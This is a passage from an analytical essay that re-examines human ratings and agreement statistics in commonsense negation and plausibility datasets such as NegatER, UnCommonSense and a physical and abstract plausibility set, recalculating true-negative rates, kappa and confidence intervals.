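All four are labelled "never true". For the statement about the pilot, the instructions note that pilots do land airplanes, but say the statement is neither grammatical nor truthful because the relation requires a description. A rater who followed this example would mark a statement "never true" because of its form, even after recognising the fact behind it.

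This favours methods that produce ungrammatical statements. Random substitution produced 77 of them and gradient ranking produced 11. If raters marked all of these "never true", then 35 of random substitution's 112 "never true" labels went to its 73 grammatical statements, a rate of 48%. For gradient ranking, 77 of 88 labels went to 139 grammatical statements, a rate of 55%. Gradient ranking would then have the higher rate, which reverses the reported order.

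| Method | "Never true", all statements | "Never true", grammatical statements only, if every ungrammatical one had the label |
|---|---|---|
| Random substitution | 74.7% | 48% |
| Antonym substitution | 61.3% | 55% |
| NegatER, gradient ranking | 58.7% | 55% |
| NegatER, no ranking | 56.0% | 52% |
| NegatER, threshold ranking | 41.3% | 33% |

The assumption can't hold exactly for every method. COMET produced 63 ungrammatical statements but only 61 labeled "never true", so raters must have rated at least two ungrammatical statements higher. That is unsurprising, because the "ungrammatical" group includes statements that raters called "partially correct or unsure".

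If raters gave the label to the same share of ungrammatical statements from both methods, gradient ranking has the higher rate among grammatical statements only when that share is above about 92%. At 92%, both rates are 56%. At 80%, random substitution leads by 69% to 57%. Without an assumption about this share, the published totals are consistent with rates from 48% to 100% for random substitution and from 55% to 63% for gradient ranking, so they don't establish which method's grammatical statements are more often false.

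The assumption is unnecessary for the 2020 ratings, because "grammatically incorrect" was one of the two reasons for choosing "false". About 40% of the random statements were ungrammatical and another 50% were factually false, so 83% of the grammatical ones were false, compared with 85% for NegatER. Random substitution's four-point lead therefore disappears among grammatical statements, although the two-point difference is too small to show that NegatER is better.

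The paper could have reported the share of grammatical statements rated "never true" without new ratings. The raters had judged grammar and truth separately, so a table of the two answers would have given this share.

### A variance of 0.364 as evidence of "high agreement"

For the 50 statements that all four annotators judged, Safavi and colleagues report an average variance in ratings of 0.364 for truthfulness, 0.418 for consistency and 0.058 for grammar. They call this high agreement and refer to earlier work on commonsense collections, *Commonsense Properties from Query Logs and Question Answering Forums* (Romero, Razniewski and colleagues, 2019).

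That work introduced Quasimodo, a collection of triples that a program built largely from questions people ask online. Someone who searches for "why do cats purr" evidently believes that cats purr. Romero and colleagues had 275 crowd workers rate triples from Quasimodo and other collections from 1 to 5 for whether they made sense, were typical and came readily to mind. Each triple received two ratings per quality. The mean variance was 0.70, which the researchers took as a sign of good agreement, though they gave no cut-off or comparison.

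Two ratings one point apart have a variance of 0.5 under the usual formula, which divides by the number of ratings minus one. A mean variance of 0.70 is therefore more disagreement than if every pair of workers had differed by exactly one point on a five-point scale. Whether that level of agreement is good depends on the purpose, but 0.70 is a weak basis for calling another variance high agreement.

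The two studies also used scales of different lengths, which changes the variance that one should expect. O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, describes a common adjustment, r(wg), which compares the observed variance with the variance of raters who choose all options equally often:

r(wg) = 1 − S² / ((A² − 1) / 12)

S² is the observed variance and A is the number of answer options. If every option is chosen equally often, the variance is 0.25 on a two-point scale, 1.25 on a four-point scale and 2 on a five-point scale.

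| Ratings | Options | Average variance | r(wg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegatER, grammar | 2 | 0.058 | 0.77 |
| NegatER, truthfulness | 4 | 0.364 | 0.71 |
| NegatER, consistency | 4 | 0.418 | 0.67 |
| Quasimodo, three qualities together | 5 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The variance for grammar is about one-sixth of the variance for truthfulness, mostly because the grammar scale is shorter. *The Relationship between Psychological Safety and Management Team Effectiveness* describes a convention in which values from 0.51 to 0.70 mean moderate agreement and values from 0.71 to 0.90 mean strong agreement. The truthfulness ratings fall at the boundary between the two.

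This adjustment assumes that raters answering at random would use all options equally. O'Neill notes that researchers disagree about what random answering looks like, and equal use is a poor guess when one label dominates. For example, raters might choose "never" 70% of the time, "sometimes" 20%, "mostly" 7% and "always" 3% without reading the statements. Coded from 0 to 3, their answers would have a variance of about 0.57, which gives an r(wg) of 0.55, or "moderate agreement".

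Krippendorff's alpha avoids this by comparing the spread within statements to the spread of all the ratings together. As Hughes (2022), in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*, shows, alpha with squared distances is

α = 1 − average variance within statements / total variance

For the truthfulness ratings, the numerator is 0.364. The result depends on the denominator:

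| Total variance of the ratings | Alpha |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 0.64 |
| 2.25 (half "never", half "always") | 0.84 |

Safavi and colleagues did not publish the total variance, and the README for their code lists two ConceptNet datasets but no human ratings from which to calculate it. The share of "never true" labels isn't enough to calculate it either. Suppose 60% of the ratings were "never". If the rest were 30% "sometimes", 8% "mostly" and 2% "always", the total variance would be 0.53 and alpha about 0.31. If the rest were spread evenly over the other three options, the total variance would be 1.23 and alpha about 0.70. The 0.364 could therefore reflect either poor agreement or agreement good enough for tentative conclusions.

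These values also hold only if Safavi and colleagues divided by three when they calculated the variance of four ratings. If they divided by four, the comparable figure is 0.485, and the three alphas in the table fall to 0.03, 0.51 and 0.78.

Even a complete alpha would not show whether raters agreed on "never true" in particular, and neither does the reported average variance of 0.364. If two raters chose "never" and two chose "sometimes" on each of the 50 shared statements, they would be evenly split over the label every time, yet the average variance would be only 0.33. If the raters were unanimous on 42 statements, and three chose "never" and one chose "always" on each of the other eight, the average variance would be 0.36.

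*Negated Complementary Commonsense using Large Language Models* (2023), a study of questions such as what a person does not feel when someone accepts their invitation, collected nine ratings per answer and required an alpha of at least 0.667. The NegatER ratings would have needed a total variance of at least 1.09 to meet that threshold. But the 2023 study's form had a single option for answers that did "not make sense" or were "incorrect", so raters could agree perfectly without showing which of the two they meant.

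### How precise the percentages are

With 150 statements per method, chance in the selection of statements matters. The 95% interval for a percentage p is approximately

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

For gradient ranking, with p = 0.587 and n = 150, this is 58.7% plus or minus 8 points, or about 51% to 67%.

| Method | "Never true" | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random substitution | 74.7% | 68% to 82% |
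| Antonym substitution | 61.3% | 54% to 69% |
| NegatER, gradient ranking | 58.7% | 51% to 67% |
| NegatER, no ranking | 56.0% | 48% to 64% |
| NegatER, threshold ranking | 41.3% | 33% to 49% |
| COMET | 40.7% | 33% to 49% |

Near the middle of this table, a difference of less than about 11 points between two methods could plausibly be due to chance. Antonym substitution, gradient ranking and no ranking placed fifth, sixth and seventh of the nine methods, but they are within 5.3 points of one another, so their order is uncertain. Threshold ranking and COMET, in the last two places, differ by only one statement, so their order is uncertain too.

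Random substitution's 16-point lead over gradient ranking and gradient ranking's 17-point lead over threshold ranking are both too large to attribute to chance. But the adjusted figures of 48% and 55% for grammatical statements are not clearly different. Random substitution had only 73 grammatical statements, and the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points. The calculation shows that ungrammatical statements could account for all of random substitution's lead, but it doesn't establish that NegatER is better.

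The intervals account only for chance in which statements the raters saw, not for rater error or differences in strictness. If one annotator used "never" more readily than the others and happened to judge more statements from one method, that method's percentage would rise. Four raters are too few to assume that such differences cancel out.

### Why nobody can observe "never"

"Never true" is a universal claim. No number of luggage trolleys full of suitcases can prove that trolleys never carry rocks, but a single trolley full of rocks refutes it and is enough to establish "sometimes true".

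Statisticians use the rule of three to describe how much a run of cases without an exception can show. Suppose an event happens in a share p of all cases. The chance of seeing none in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing none satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A traveller who has looked at 300 random luggage trolleys and seen no rocks can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% carry rocks. To lower that limit to one in a million, the traveller would need to see three million trolleys without rocks. Even then, the traveller could conclude only that trolleys carry rocks extremely rarely, not that they never do. In practice, nobody sees a random sample of trolleys, and someone who sees them only at airports learns little about those that end up on building sites.

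The same limit applies to "always true". The instructions give this label to "basketballs are round", "shoes are used for protecting feet" and "books are written by people". A punctured basketball, a pair of shoes made for display and a book written by a language model are all exceptions, though most readers would still accept the statements.

Raters don't always have to rely on experience. "Swimming is used for traveling on land", another of the "never true" examples, is false because of what swimming means. Raters could look up the abbreviation of gross domestic product, since they were allowed to use a search engine. "Never" is a reasonable label for statements like these. It is much harder to justify for claims about the use of an object or the possible consequences of an action, and NegatER's candidates include many of these.

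People also use the ends of a scale differently. Nighojkar and colleagues found that some people choose the lowest point for claims they merely have no reason to believe. In *Shades of Zero*, some participants did not choose "impossible" even for phrases that were meant to be impossible. If NegatER's raters included both kinds of people, two raters with the same beliefs about luggage trolleys would have marked the trolley claim differently, one as "never true" and the other as "sometimes true".

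A question with an explicit threshold would reduce this ambiguity. For example, researchers could ask raters, "Out of 1,000 ordinary uses of a luggage trolley, in how many would someone be moving rocks?", and offer "fewer than 1" as the lowest answer. Raters would still be guessing, but all at the same quantity, and researchers could check the answers by observing a sample of trolley uses.

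## A yes-or-no question and a test set of known negatives (UnCommonSense, 2022)

A year after Safavi and colleagues published their ratings, Hiba Arnaout and three colleagues had crowd workers judge NegatER's output again, answering only "yes" or "no". They report in *UnCommonSense* that about 74% of the statements NegatER proposed as false were false. The original study found 59% for one version of NegatER and 41% for the other. Both teams also tested programs on negative statements that volunteers had entered by hand, and those tests do yield a true-negative rate.

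### Missing is not the same as false

A knowledge base is a stored collection of statements. Under the closed-world assumption, any statement missing from it is false, which works for a complete list such as an airline's bookings. Under the open-world assumption, a missing statement is unknown. Arnaout (2023), in *Enriching Open-world Knowledge Graphs with Expressive Negative Statements*, points out that in medicine, knowing that two substances do not react is different from having no record of a reaction.

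Commonsense collections are far from complete, so the open-world assumption suits them better. Ascent, the collection used in *UnCommonSense*, holds 2 million statements extracted from web text but lacks the statement that elephants have eyes. A program that treated every statement missing from Ascent as false would conclude that elephants have no eyes.

The team made the closed-world assumption only within groups of similar things. For "elephant", their program finds concepts that are close in meaning and share a category with it, such as tiger, lion and horse. It collects what Ascent records about those animals and removes whatever Ascent also records about elephants. The remaining phrases, such as "can jump", "has hoof" and "eat grass", are candidates for things that are not true of elephants. The program drops a candidate if it closely resembles a known fact about elephants, or if BERT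 ranks "elephant" among its top guesses for the missing word in "___ eat grass". It also drops phrases that fit too many concepts, such as "is amazing". It then ranks the rest by how many similar animals they hold for, which puts "elephants cannot jump" first.

Neither check compares a candidate with the facts, so the team still needed people to judge the results.

### What the raters accepted

The team picked 200 concepts at random and took the two top-ranked negations for each concept from each of eight methods. For each of the 3,200 negations, three workers on Mechanical Turk answered yes or no to "Is this statement truly negative?", then said how interesting the statement was.

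| Source of the negations | Wrong, according to raters | Interest (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Anything missing from Ascent | 7% | 0.07 |
| UnCommonSense, best version | 25% | 0.50 |
| NegatER, gradient ranking | 26% | 0.29 |
| NegatER, threshold ranking | 27% | 0.28 |
| Quasimodo's negated statements | 61% | 0.32 |
| GPT-3, completing negated sentences | 63% | 0.30 |

The paper's text gives the first figure as 0.07%, but its table gives a share of 0.07, or 7%. The text's figure appears to be an error, since 0.07% of 400 negations would be less than one.

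*UnCommonSense* calls the middle column "false negatives". It is the share of proposed negations that are wrong, so subtracting it from 100% gives the negative predictive value, which is also what NegatER's "never true" percentage measures. The closed-world method has the highest value, 93%, because it picks phrases almost at random, and such phrases are nearly always false of a given concept. For example, one of its negations is that rabbits are not related to bribery.

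Fleiss's kappa for the yes-or-no question was 0.46. Averaged over the eight methods, raters rejected about a third of the negations, so chance agreement was about 0.67² + 0.33² = 0.56. A kappa of 0.46 therefore means that two raters gave the same answer about 76% of the time. With three raters per statement, about 64% of verdicts were unanimous and the other 36% were two against one.

In a follow-up study, the team removed one component of their method at a time and asked raters the same question. Kappa fell to 0.33. Raters again rejected about a third of the negations, so the prevalence effect can't explain the drop. Part of the reason may be that the follow-up left out the first study's 400 closed-world negations, most of which were absurd and easy to judge.

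### Statements that resist yes or no

The team prints five of NegatER's statements as examples and marks three of them with a question mark instead of a verdict. One is (elephant, interested), which doesn't say what the elephant is interested in. Another is (acne, become unresponsive), which may be a fragment of a sentence about treatment. The third, that the rabbit is the most important animal, is an opinion. The raters could answer only yes or no, and three such answers always produce a majority, so even unclear statements like these would still get a verdict.

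How much this matters depends on how many such statements there were. Raters accepted 296 (74%) of the gradient version's 400 negations. If 80 of the 400 had no right answer, the acceptance rate for the other 320 could range from 68% (216 accepted, if raters accepted all 80) to 93% (296 accepted, if they rejected all 80).

Opinions cause a similar problem. Whether a rater marks "Football is boring" as true depends on whether they like football, so the answers record the raters' tastes. The team attributed the modest kappa to statements like this. Their method filters out some vague and opinionated phrases, but the methods they compared it with don't.

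Other statements are partly true. "Lions do not have manes" is right about females and wrong about most adult males. On NegatER's four-point scale, a rater could call "lions have manes" sometimes or mostly true. The yes-or-no question has no middle answer and doesn't specify how many exceptions a negation can have.

Some statements have an answer that few crowd workers would know. The team's examples of true negations include "yawning is not attenuated by atropine" and "vinegar has no iron". But atropine suppresses some drug-induced yawning in rats, and many vinegars contain a little iron.

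### Why NegatER scored higher the second time

The second study differed from the first in almost every respect.

| | Safavi and colleagues | *UnCommonSense* |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | ConceptNet | Ascent |
| Sampling | 30 random statements for each of five relations | Two top-ranked statements for each of 200 concepts |
| Question | How often is it true? (four options) | Is it truly negative? (yes or no) |
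| Raters | Four recruited annotators, with a shared set of 50 statements | Crowd workers, three per statement |
| Gradient ranking | 58.7% "never true" | 74% truly negative |
| Threshold ranking | 41.3% "never true" | 73% truly negative |

The gaps of 15 and 32 points are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of statements, which could shift the results by about 9 points either way. The new question probably explains some of the rise, because a rater who would have chosen "sometimes true" may well accept the negation when the only options are yes and no. But for the question to explain the whole rise, raters would have had to accept the negations of 37% of the gradient-ranked statements rated above "never true", and of 54% of the threshold-ranked ones. That is possible, but neither study tested it.

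The source data could also have raised the figures. Ascent's phrases come from web pages, and swapping them between concepts produces statements such as (vinegar, stocked with herb), which is easier to reject than the idea of using a luggage trolley to move rocks.

The sampling may matter most for threshold ranking. Safavi and colleagues put the most plausible candidates first, so the top two for each concept should be nearly true. *UnCommonSense* describes NegatER as ranking the most negative statements first. If the *UnCommonSense* team took their two statements from the most negative end, this choice alone could have moved threshold ranking from far behind gradient ranking to almost level with it.

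To isolate the effect of the scale, a team would have to give the same statements to two randomly chosen groups of raters and ask one group the four-point question and the other the yes-or-no question.

### Testing methods on negatives they did not produce

ConceptNet has six negated relations, such as NotDesires and NotCapableOf, and volunteers contributed most of the statements that use them. *UnCommonSense* collected 14,100 of these statements and counted how many each method had found. The share found is a true-negative rate for the falsehoods on the list, because the denominator includes the ones a method missed.

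When each method produced ten negations per concept and close paraphrases counted as matches, UnCommonSense found 26.1% of the negations on the volunteers' list and gradient-ranked NegatER found 9.6%. Raters had judged the two methods almost equally accurate, at 75% and 74%. Methods that look for noteworthy negations have an advantage on this test, because the volunteers wrote down what they thought worth denying and other true negations earn no credit.

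The team also used 100 multiple-choice questions, each with one right and four wrong answers. A program crossed out any answer that matched a method's negations.

| Method | Wrong answers crossed out (of 400) | Right answers crossed out (of 100) | Share of crossed-out answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything missing from Ascent | 290 (72.5%) | 72 | 80% |
| UnCommonSense | 108 (27%) | 22 | 83% |
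| NegatER | 35 (9%) | 11 | 76% |

The first column of figures gives the true-negative rate, and the last gives the negative predictive value. Crossing out answers at random would give a negative predictive value of 80%, because four in five answers are wrong. On this test, none of the three methods is clearly better than chance, even though raters accepted at least 74% of their negations. The test is stricter than the ratings, because a wrong answer to such a question can be reasonable but not the best.

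### A true-negative rate from precision and recall

Safavi and colleagues had already used ConceptNet's negated relations to test classifiers. They removed "Not" from each relation, so a volunteer's statement that lions do not live in the sea, for example, would become the false claim that they do. The resulting dataset, ConceptNet-TN (for "true negatives"), has a test set of 3,278 triples, half true and half false.

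They trained BERT on true triples and on false ones from various sources, including NegatER, then measured its precision and recall on this set. Precision (P) is the share of triples marked true that are actually true. Recall (R) is the share of true triples that the classifier marks true. They did not report the true-negative rate, but it can be calculated from P and R because the set is balanced.

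Let N be the number of true triples, which is also the number of false ones. The classifier correctly marks R · N triples true. Since these make up a share P of everything it marks true, it also wrongly marks R · N · (1 − P) / P false triples true. Dividing by N gives the share of false triples it accepts, so

true-negative rate = 1 − R · (1 − P) / P

For BERT trained on random negatives, P is 0.713 and R is 0.858, so the true-negative rate is 1 − 0.858 · 0.287 / 0.713 = 0.65. On a balanced set, accuracy is the average of recall and the true-negative rate. The average of 85.8% and 65.4% is 75.6%, which matches the reported accuracy.

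| False triples used in training | Accuracy | Recall | True-negative rate | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.6% | 85.8% | 65% | 82% |
| NegatER, threshold ranking | 77.0% | 80.7% | 73% | 79% |
| NegatER, gradient ranking | 76.5% | 76.5% | 77% | 77% |
| NegatER, no ranking | 75.6% | 73.4% | 78% | 75% |

These rates describe the trained classifiers, not NegatER's ability to generate false statements.

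Most of the rise from 65% to 77% comes from rejecting more triples overall, including true ones. Compared with the classifier trained on random negatives, the gradient-ranked one rejects about 184 more false triples and about 153 more true ones, a net gain of 31 correct answers out of 3,278. The unranked version has the highest true-negative rate but no gain in accuracy. As the true-negative rate rises, the negative predictive value falls, because a larger share of the rejected triples are true.

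### The rate depends on which falsehoods are in the test

BERT reached 95.4% accuracy on the older ConceptNet benchmark, whose false triples were made at random. Even if every error were a false triple marked true, its true-negative rate there would be at least 2 · 95.4% − 100%, or about 91%. On ConceptNet-TN, BERT trained on random negatives had a true-negative rate of 65%.

Harder falsehoods explain only part of the drop, since the older benchmark also had nearly three times as many training triples. But recall was at least 91% on the older benchmark and 86% on ConceptNet-TN, so it fell by at most 14 points, while the true-negative rate fell by at least 25.

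A test of known negatives can also be easier than it looks. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Say What You Mean!*, built a balanced set of 4,000 triples from ConceptNet-TN. Of its 2,000 negatives, 1,084 are about what someone does not want, but only 73 of its positives are about what someone wants. Among statements about what kind of thing something is, 813 are positive and only 108 are negative.

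A program that used only the relation, always assigning its more common label, would be right on 75% of this set and reject 81% of the negatives. If the labels within each relation are similarly imbalanced in ConceptNet-TN, BERT's 76% accuracy there is weak evidence that it can recognise a false statement. BERT could have benefited from the imbalance if its cut-off scores were tuned separately for each relation on similar data, as they were for the classifier that ranks NegatER's candidates.

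The rate also depends on the task. Chen and colleagues gave a version of InstructGPT, a 2022 language model, ten worked examples before testing it on each triple. It rejected 85% of the negatives when asked yes-or-no questions, but included a negation for only 61% when asked to write a true sentence from keywords such as "lion, located at, ocean". Newer models are far stronger, but *Commonsense Knowledge with Negation* (Wang, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) still found commonsense statements with negation challenging for language models.

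### How reliable the volunteers' negatives are

The negatives in these tests are independent of the ratings and of the methods under test, but they aren't necessarily all false. According to Havasi, Speer and Alonso in *ConceptNet 3*, volunteers typed sentences into a website and a program matched them against patterns, some of which detected negation. Each statement started with a score of 1, for the person who entered it. Other volunteers could raise the score by entering the same statement, or change it by voting. In 2002, judges rated about three quarters of a sample from the whole collection "largely true".

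A low score doesn't mean that a statement is false. Havasi and colleagues found that statements scoring zero or less were usually unhelpful or nonsensical, such as "A garage is for asdfghjkl". Negated statements that people supported are therefore a better source of known negatives than positive statements that people voted down.

Even the supported negatives rarely mean "never true". Diochnos (2013), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Large Network Analysis*, counted 13,510 English negatives with positive scores in ConceptNet 4, of which only 187 (1.4%) are marked "never". The database treats "not", "rarely" and "never" alike as negative. It also contains both "man is a kind of animal" and "man is not animal", each with a positive score.

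Removing "Not" can therefore turn a reasonable denial into a claim that is sometimes true. The set from Chen and colleagues labels the triple (person, desires, eat alone) as false. InstructGPT correctly wrote that some people desire to eat alone, but the scoring counted this as an error because the sentence had no negation. The *UnCommonSense* list includes the statement that a tortoise is not a turtle, which fits everyday British usage, but zoologists classify tortoises as turtles.

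Mislabelled triples make a good classifier look worse. If a share e of the "false" triples are really true, and the classifier accepts them as often as other true triples, then

measured rate = (1 − e) · real rate + e · (1 − R)

For BERT trained on random negatives, the measured true-negative rate is 65% and R is 86%. If 10% of the negatives were really true, the real true-negative rate would be about 71%. If 20% were, it would be about 78%. Checking a random sample of 200 negatives against reliable sources would estimate e to within about 4 percentage points if e is near 10%.

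## Ten ratings for each statement and where they disagree (physical and abstract plausibility, 2023)

In JOCI and *UnCommonSense*, three people judged each statement, which is too few to tell one careless worker from real disagreement. For *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement*, Eichel and Schulte im Walde (2023) collected about ten ratings for each of 2,160 short statements. Half came from Wikipedia. The other half were random recombinations that should have been implausible, yet raters clearly agreed on "implausible" for only 5% of them.

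### Making implausible events

Each statement is a subject, a verb and an object, such as "cat eats sardine". Eichel and Schulte im Walde extracted about 62,000 of these triples from 50,000 random Wikipedia articles and assumed they described plausible events.

Earlier datasets dealt mostly with physical events. "Rain breaks belly" conflicts with common knowledge about rain, but it is harder to say what is wrong with "humour requires merger". To find out whether abstract words change people's judgements, the researchers used published concreteness scores to choose words that were highly abstract, highly concrete or in between. The subject, verb and object could each come from any of these three levels, which gives 27 combinations. The researchers drew 40 triples from each combination, or 1,080 in all.

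To make the implausible half, they replaced two of the three words in a triple with random words that occur in the same position elsewhere. Replacing only one word had left too many plausible results, such as "jurisdiction evaluates reaction". They discarded any recombination already in the Wikipedia collection and again drew 40 for each combination. The recombined triples are likely to describe implausible events, but they are not known negatives.

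Eichel and Schulte im Walde state that they do not measure truth, so "implausible" does not mean false here. They count eating a pebble as plausible, because someone could do it, and eating a skyscraper as implausible.

### A slider that starts in the middle

Workers on Mechanical Turk saw one sentence at a time and moved a slider towards "implausible" or "plausible". The positions were coded from 1 to 5, and the slider started at 3. Workers were told that they had to move it and that they should trust their gut feeling.

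A slider that starts in the middle doesn't suggest an answer, and the rule exposes workers who click through without reading. But workers have no way to answer "I don't know", so someone who cannot work out what "humour requires merger" means still has to pick a side. If they nudge the slider to 2, the data show a mild judgement of "implausible", the same as if they had understood the sentence and found it a little odd. Workers also had no box for nonsense, although JOCI had one.

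Raters who don't know whether a statement is true can therefore appear to disagree, and occasionally to agree. If nine raters each decide by coin toss, seven or more will give the same answer 18% of the time.

Defining the middle of the scale avoids some of this. *Fast hierarchical processing of orthographic and semantic parafoveal information during natural reading* used a seven-point scale on which 1 meant that a sentence made no sense, 4 that it was unlikely but still possible, and 7 that it was fully acceptable. Implausible sentences, such as one about cooking porridge in a kettle, averaged 3.2, just below "unlikely but still possible". Eichel and Schulte im Walde labelled only the two ends of their slider, so a 2 on it can't be interpreted in this way.

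### Screening that favours "plausible"

Every batch of 24 triples came with one check sentence, such as "baker bakes cake" or "grandmother drinks stone". Eichel and Schulte im Walde discarded all ratings from workers who failed a check, then applied several other filters.

| After this step | Ratings left | Triples left |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 22,593 | 2,160 |
| Failed checks and unmoved sliders removed | 21,317 | 2,148 |
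| Workers who mostly contradicted the original label removed | 19,895 | 2,081 |
| Workers with fewer than ten ratings removed | 16,875 | 1,840 |
| Workers with low approval rates removed | 16,602 | 1,819 |
| Workers who agreed too little with others removed | 15,571 | 1,733 |

The remaining triples have between 8 and 12 ratings each, with an average of 8.9.

Two of these filters would remove a worker who always answered "implausible" but keep one who always answered "plausible". The filter in the third row removed workers who rated Wikipedia triples implausible more than 75% of the time. The last filter required workers to match others on more than 40% of shared triples, on average. Since 69% of the final ratings were on the plausible side, a worker who always chose "plausible" would match others about 69% of the time and pass, while one who always chose "implausible" would match about 31%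 of the time and fail.

The check sentences could not reliably catch a worker who always chose "plausible". Ten of the 20 checks were plausible, and the researchers later dropped three of the implausible ones, including "water cuts ball", because a high-pressure jet might do it. Such a worker would therefore fail only 7 of the 20 checks in a single batch. Some of the lean towards "plausible" in the results may come from this screening.

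### How the ratings came out

Eichel and Schulte im Walde gave a triple a clear label if at least 70% of its ratings were on one side of the slider.

| Origin of the triple | Clearly "plausible" | No clear majority | Clearly "implausible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (862) | 622 (72%) | 229 (27%) | 11 (1%) |
| Recombined (871) | 309 (35%) | 516 (59%) | 46 (5%) |

Some recombined triples describe ordinary events, so not all of them are implausible. If they all were, and every Wikipedia triple were plausible, the clear label "implausible" would have a true-negative rate of 5% and a negative predictive value of 81% (46 of 57). A label can therefore be fairly reliable when raters use it and still miss nearly all implausible triples.

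The 5% is lower than random guessing would produce. With nine ratings, a 70% majority takes seven, and nine people tossing coins would reach that majority for "implausible" on about 9% of triples. The raters reached it less often because they leaned towards "plausible".

The same lean may explain much of the disagreement. Eichel and Schulte im Walde conclude that people disagree more about implausible events, and more than twice as many recombined triples lacked a clear majority. But if people generally give a sentence the benefit of the doubt, an odd sentence will lead some of them to call it implausible, which brings the vote closer to even. Their plot fits this account, because among the recombined triples, the ratings came closer together again for the ones that raters found most implausible.

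Raters judged triples with abstract words "implausible" even less often. The published proportions imply that, among recombined triples with a clear majority, the majority chose "implausible" for 22 of 104 with a highly concrete object and 5 of 129 with a highly abstract one. Eichel and Schulte im Walde suggest that concrete words evoke a fixed picture that a strange event contradicts, whereas abstract words leave readers free to find an interpretation that works. For example, a cooperative reader can probably think of some sense in which humour requires a merger.

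Their agreement score, a "soft Jaccard coefficient", was 0.64. They divided the number of triples on which two workers chose the same side by the number both had rated, so it measures raw agreement on two labels. With 69% of ratings on the plausible side, chance alone would give about 0.69² + 0.31² = 0.57. That makes kappa roughly 0.16, even though the researchers had already removed the workers who agreed least with the rest.

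### Two statements with a mean of 3

A divided group and an undecided one can give the same average rating. Suppose ten people rate "water cuts ball". Five think of industrial water jets and choose 5, while the other five think of a garden hose and choose 1, so the average is 3. If ten people rate "humour requires merger" and all choose 3 because they have no idea, the average is also 3.

| Statement | Ratings | Mean | Variance |
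|---|---|---|---|
| Water cuts ball | five 1s, five 5s | 3 | 4.44 |
| Humour requires merger, if 3 is allowed | ten 3s | 3 | 0 |
| Humour requires merger, if 3 is forbidden | five 2s, five 4s | 3 | 1.11 |

If raters can leave the slider in the middle, the variance separates the two statements completely. Eichel and Schulte im Walde discarded ratings of 3, so the second row could not occur in their data, and the ten undecided raters would have to split between 2 and 4. The variances would still differ, but that difference disappears if a researcher merges 1 with 2 and 4 with 5. Both statements then have five votes on each side and the same label, "no majority".

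Anyone who has the individual ratings can avoid this loss. Eichel and Schulte im Walde published theirs, along with three summaries: the 70% majority, the share of ratings at each point on the scale, and the output of a program called MACE. MACE estimates how trustworthy each worker is and infers a single correct label. This is useful if disagreement is mostly error, but the shares are more useful if people really see the statements differently.

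### Evidence that disagreement is error

The case for averaging away disagreement is strongest when sentences leave little to disagree about. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, had 244 crowd workers judge 2,000 sentences from a benchmark called ComVE, with five workers per sentence. The sentences are simple, such as "He drinks milk" and "He drinks apple". The workers were unanimous on 1,249 of them, split four to one on 497 and split three to two on 254. The lone dissenters on about a quarter of the sentences more likely misread them or made a slip than held unusual views.

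The form of the question also affected how much people differed. In a separate test, six annotators judged answers about four everyday topics, first as options on a four-point scale and then as true-or-false statements. On three of the topics, their average strictness differed less in the true-or-false version. On bad weather, the standard deviation of their averages fell from 0.16 to 0.05, which suggests that the annotators' differences did not come only from different beliefs about storms.

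If workers' errors are independent, a majority vote is rarely wrong. If each worker also has the same chance e of a wrong answer on every sentence, all five are right with probability (1 − e)⁵. Votes were unanimous on 62% of sentences, and setting (1 − e)⁵ to 62% gives e = 9%. The majority of five would then be wrong on about 0.6% of sentences.

But this model doesn't fit the rest of the data. It predicts about 617 four-to-one splits and 134 three-to-two splits, whereas Kejriwal and colleagues found 497 and 254. The extra three-to-two splits can't come merely from a few careless workers, unless those workers happened to rate the same sentences. Some sentences must be harder than others or open to more than one reading. Filtering the workers also supports this. When Kejriwal and colleagues excluded people who had rated few sentences, the differences in average strictness shrank, but the disagreement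 tied to particular sentences hardly changed.

Two members of the same team later collected graded ratings for this benchmark. Nananukul, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *The plausibility machine commonsense (PMC) dataset*, had a large crowd of workers re-annotate it, arguing that plausibility is too subjective for a choice between "plausible" and "implausible" and that valid labels require several ratings per statement. These two reasons are in tension, because if plausibility is subjective, extra ratings show how opinion is distributed, and there may be no single valid label to confirm.

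### Evidence that people really differ

Real differences between people are easiest to see in statements they would still disagree about if they took more care. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* reports that 12 of 21 people agreed that "eighty percent of success is showing up", a split that could arise without anyone misreading the sentence.

The study scores each statement by how widely its raters, about 23 on average, share a view of it. The score is the geometric mean of consensus and awareness. Consensus is |2p − 1|, where p is the share of raters who agree with the statement. It is 100% if they all agree or all disagree, and 0% if they split evenly. Awareness is the share of raters who correctly predict what most others think. For "experience is imperative to run a country", 19 of 22 raters agreed and 21 expected others to agree,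 so consensus was 73%, awareness 95% and the score 83%.

Statements classed as facts scored 9.4 points higher on average than those classed as opinions. Careless clicking would affect both kinds alike, so the gap more likely comes from their content. Literal statements also drew more agreement than figures of speech, and statements about the physical world drew more than those about society. Similarly, Eichel and Schulte im Walde's raters agreed more on implausible events when those events involved concrete things.

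The study's other main figure is weaker evidence. The researchers repeatedly divided the raters into two random halves and scored the statements separately for each half. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.60, which the researchers interpret as a sign of how much people's common sense varies. But each half had only about a dozen raters per statement, so the scores would differ by chance even if both halves held the same mix of views. The raters also all lived in the United States, and a worldwide sample might well be more divided.

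Each account fits only some statements. The one rater who disagreed about "He drinks apple" is probably wrong, but people who disagree about an aphorism on success aren't making an error. Many of Eichel and Schulte im Walde's triples fall in between, because a three-word sentence with no context lets each reader imagine a different scene. A researcher could separate the two causes by showing the same people the same triples a few weeks later. Those who change their answers were probably guessing, and those who repeat them more likely have a settled reading of the sentence.

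### An option that nobody used (STRIVE, 2026)

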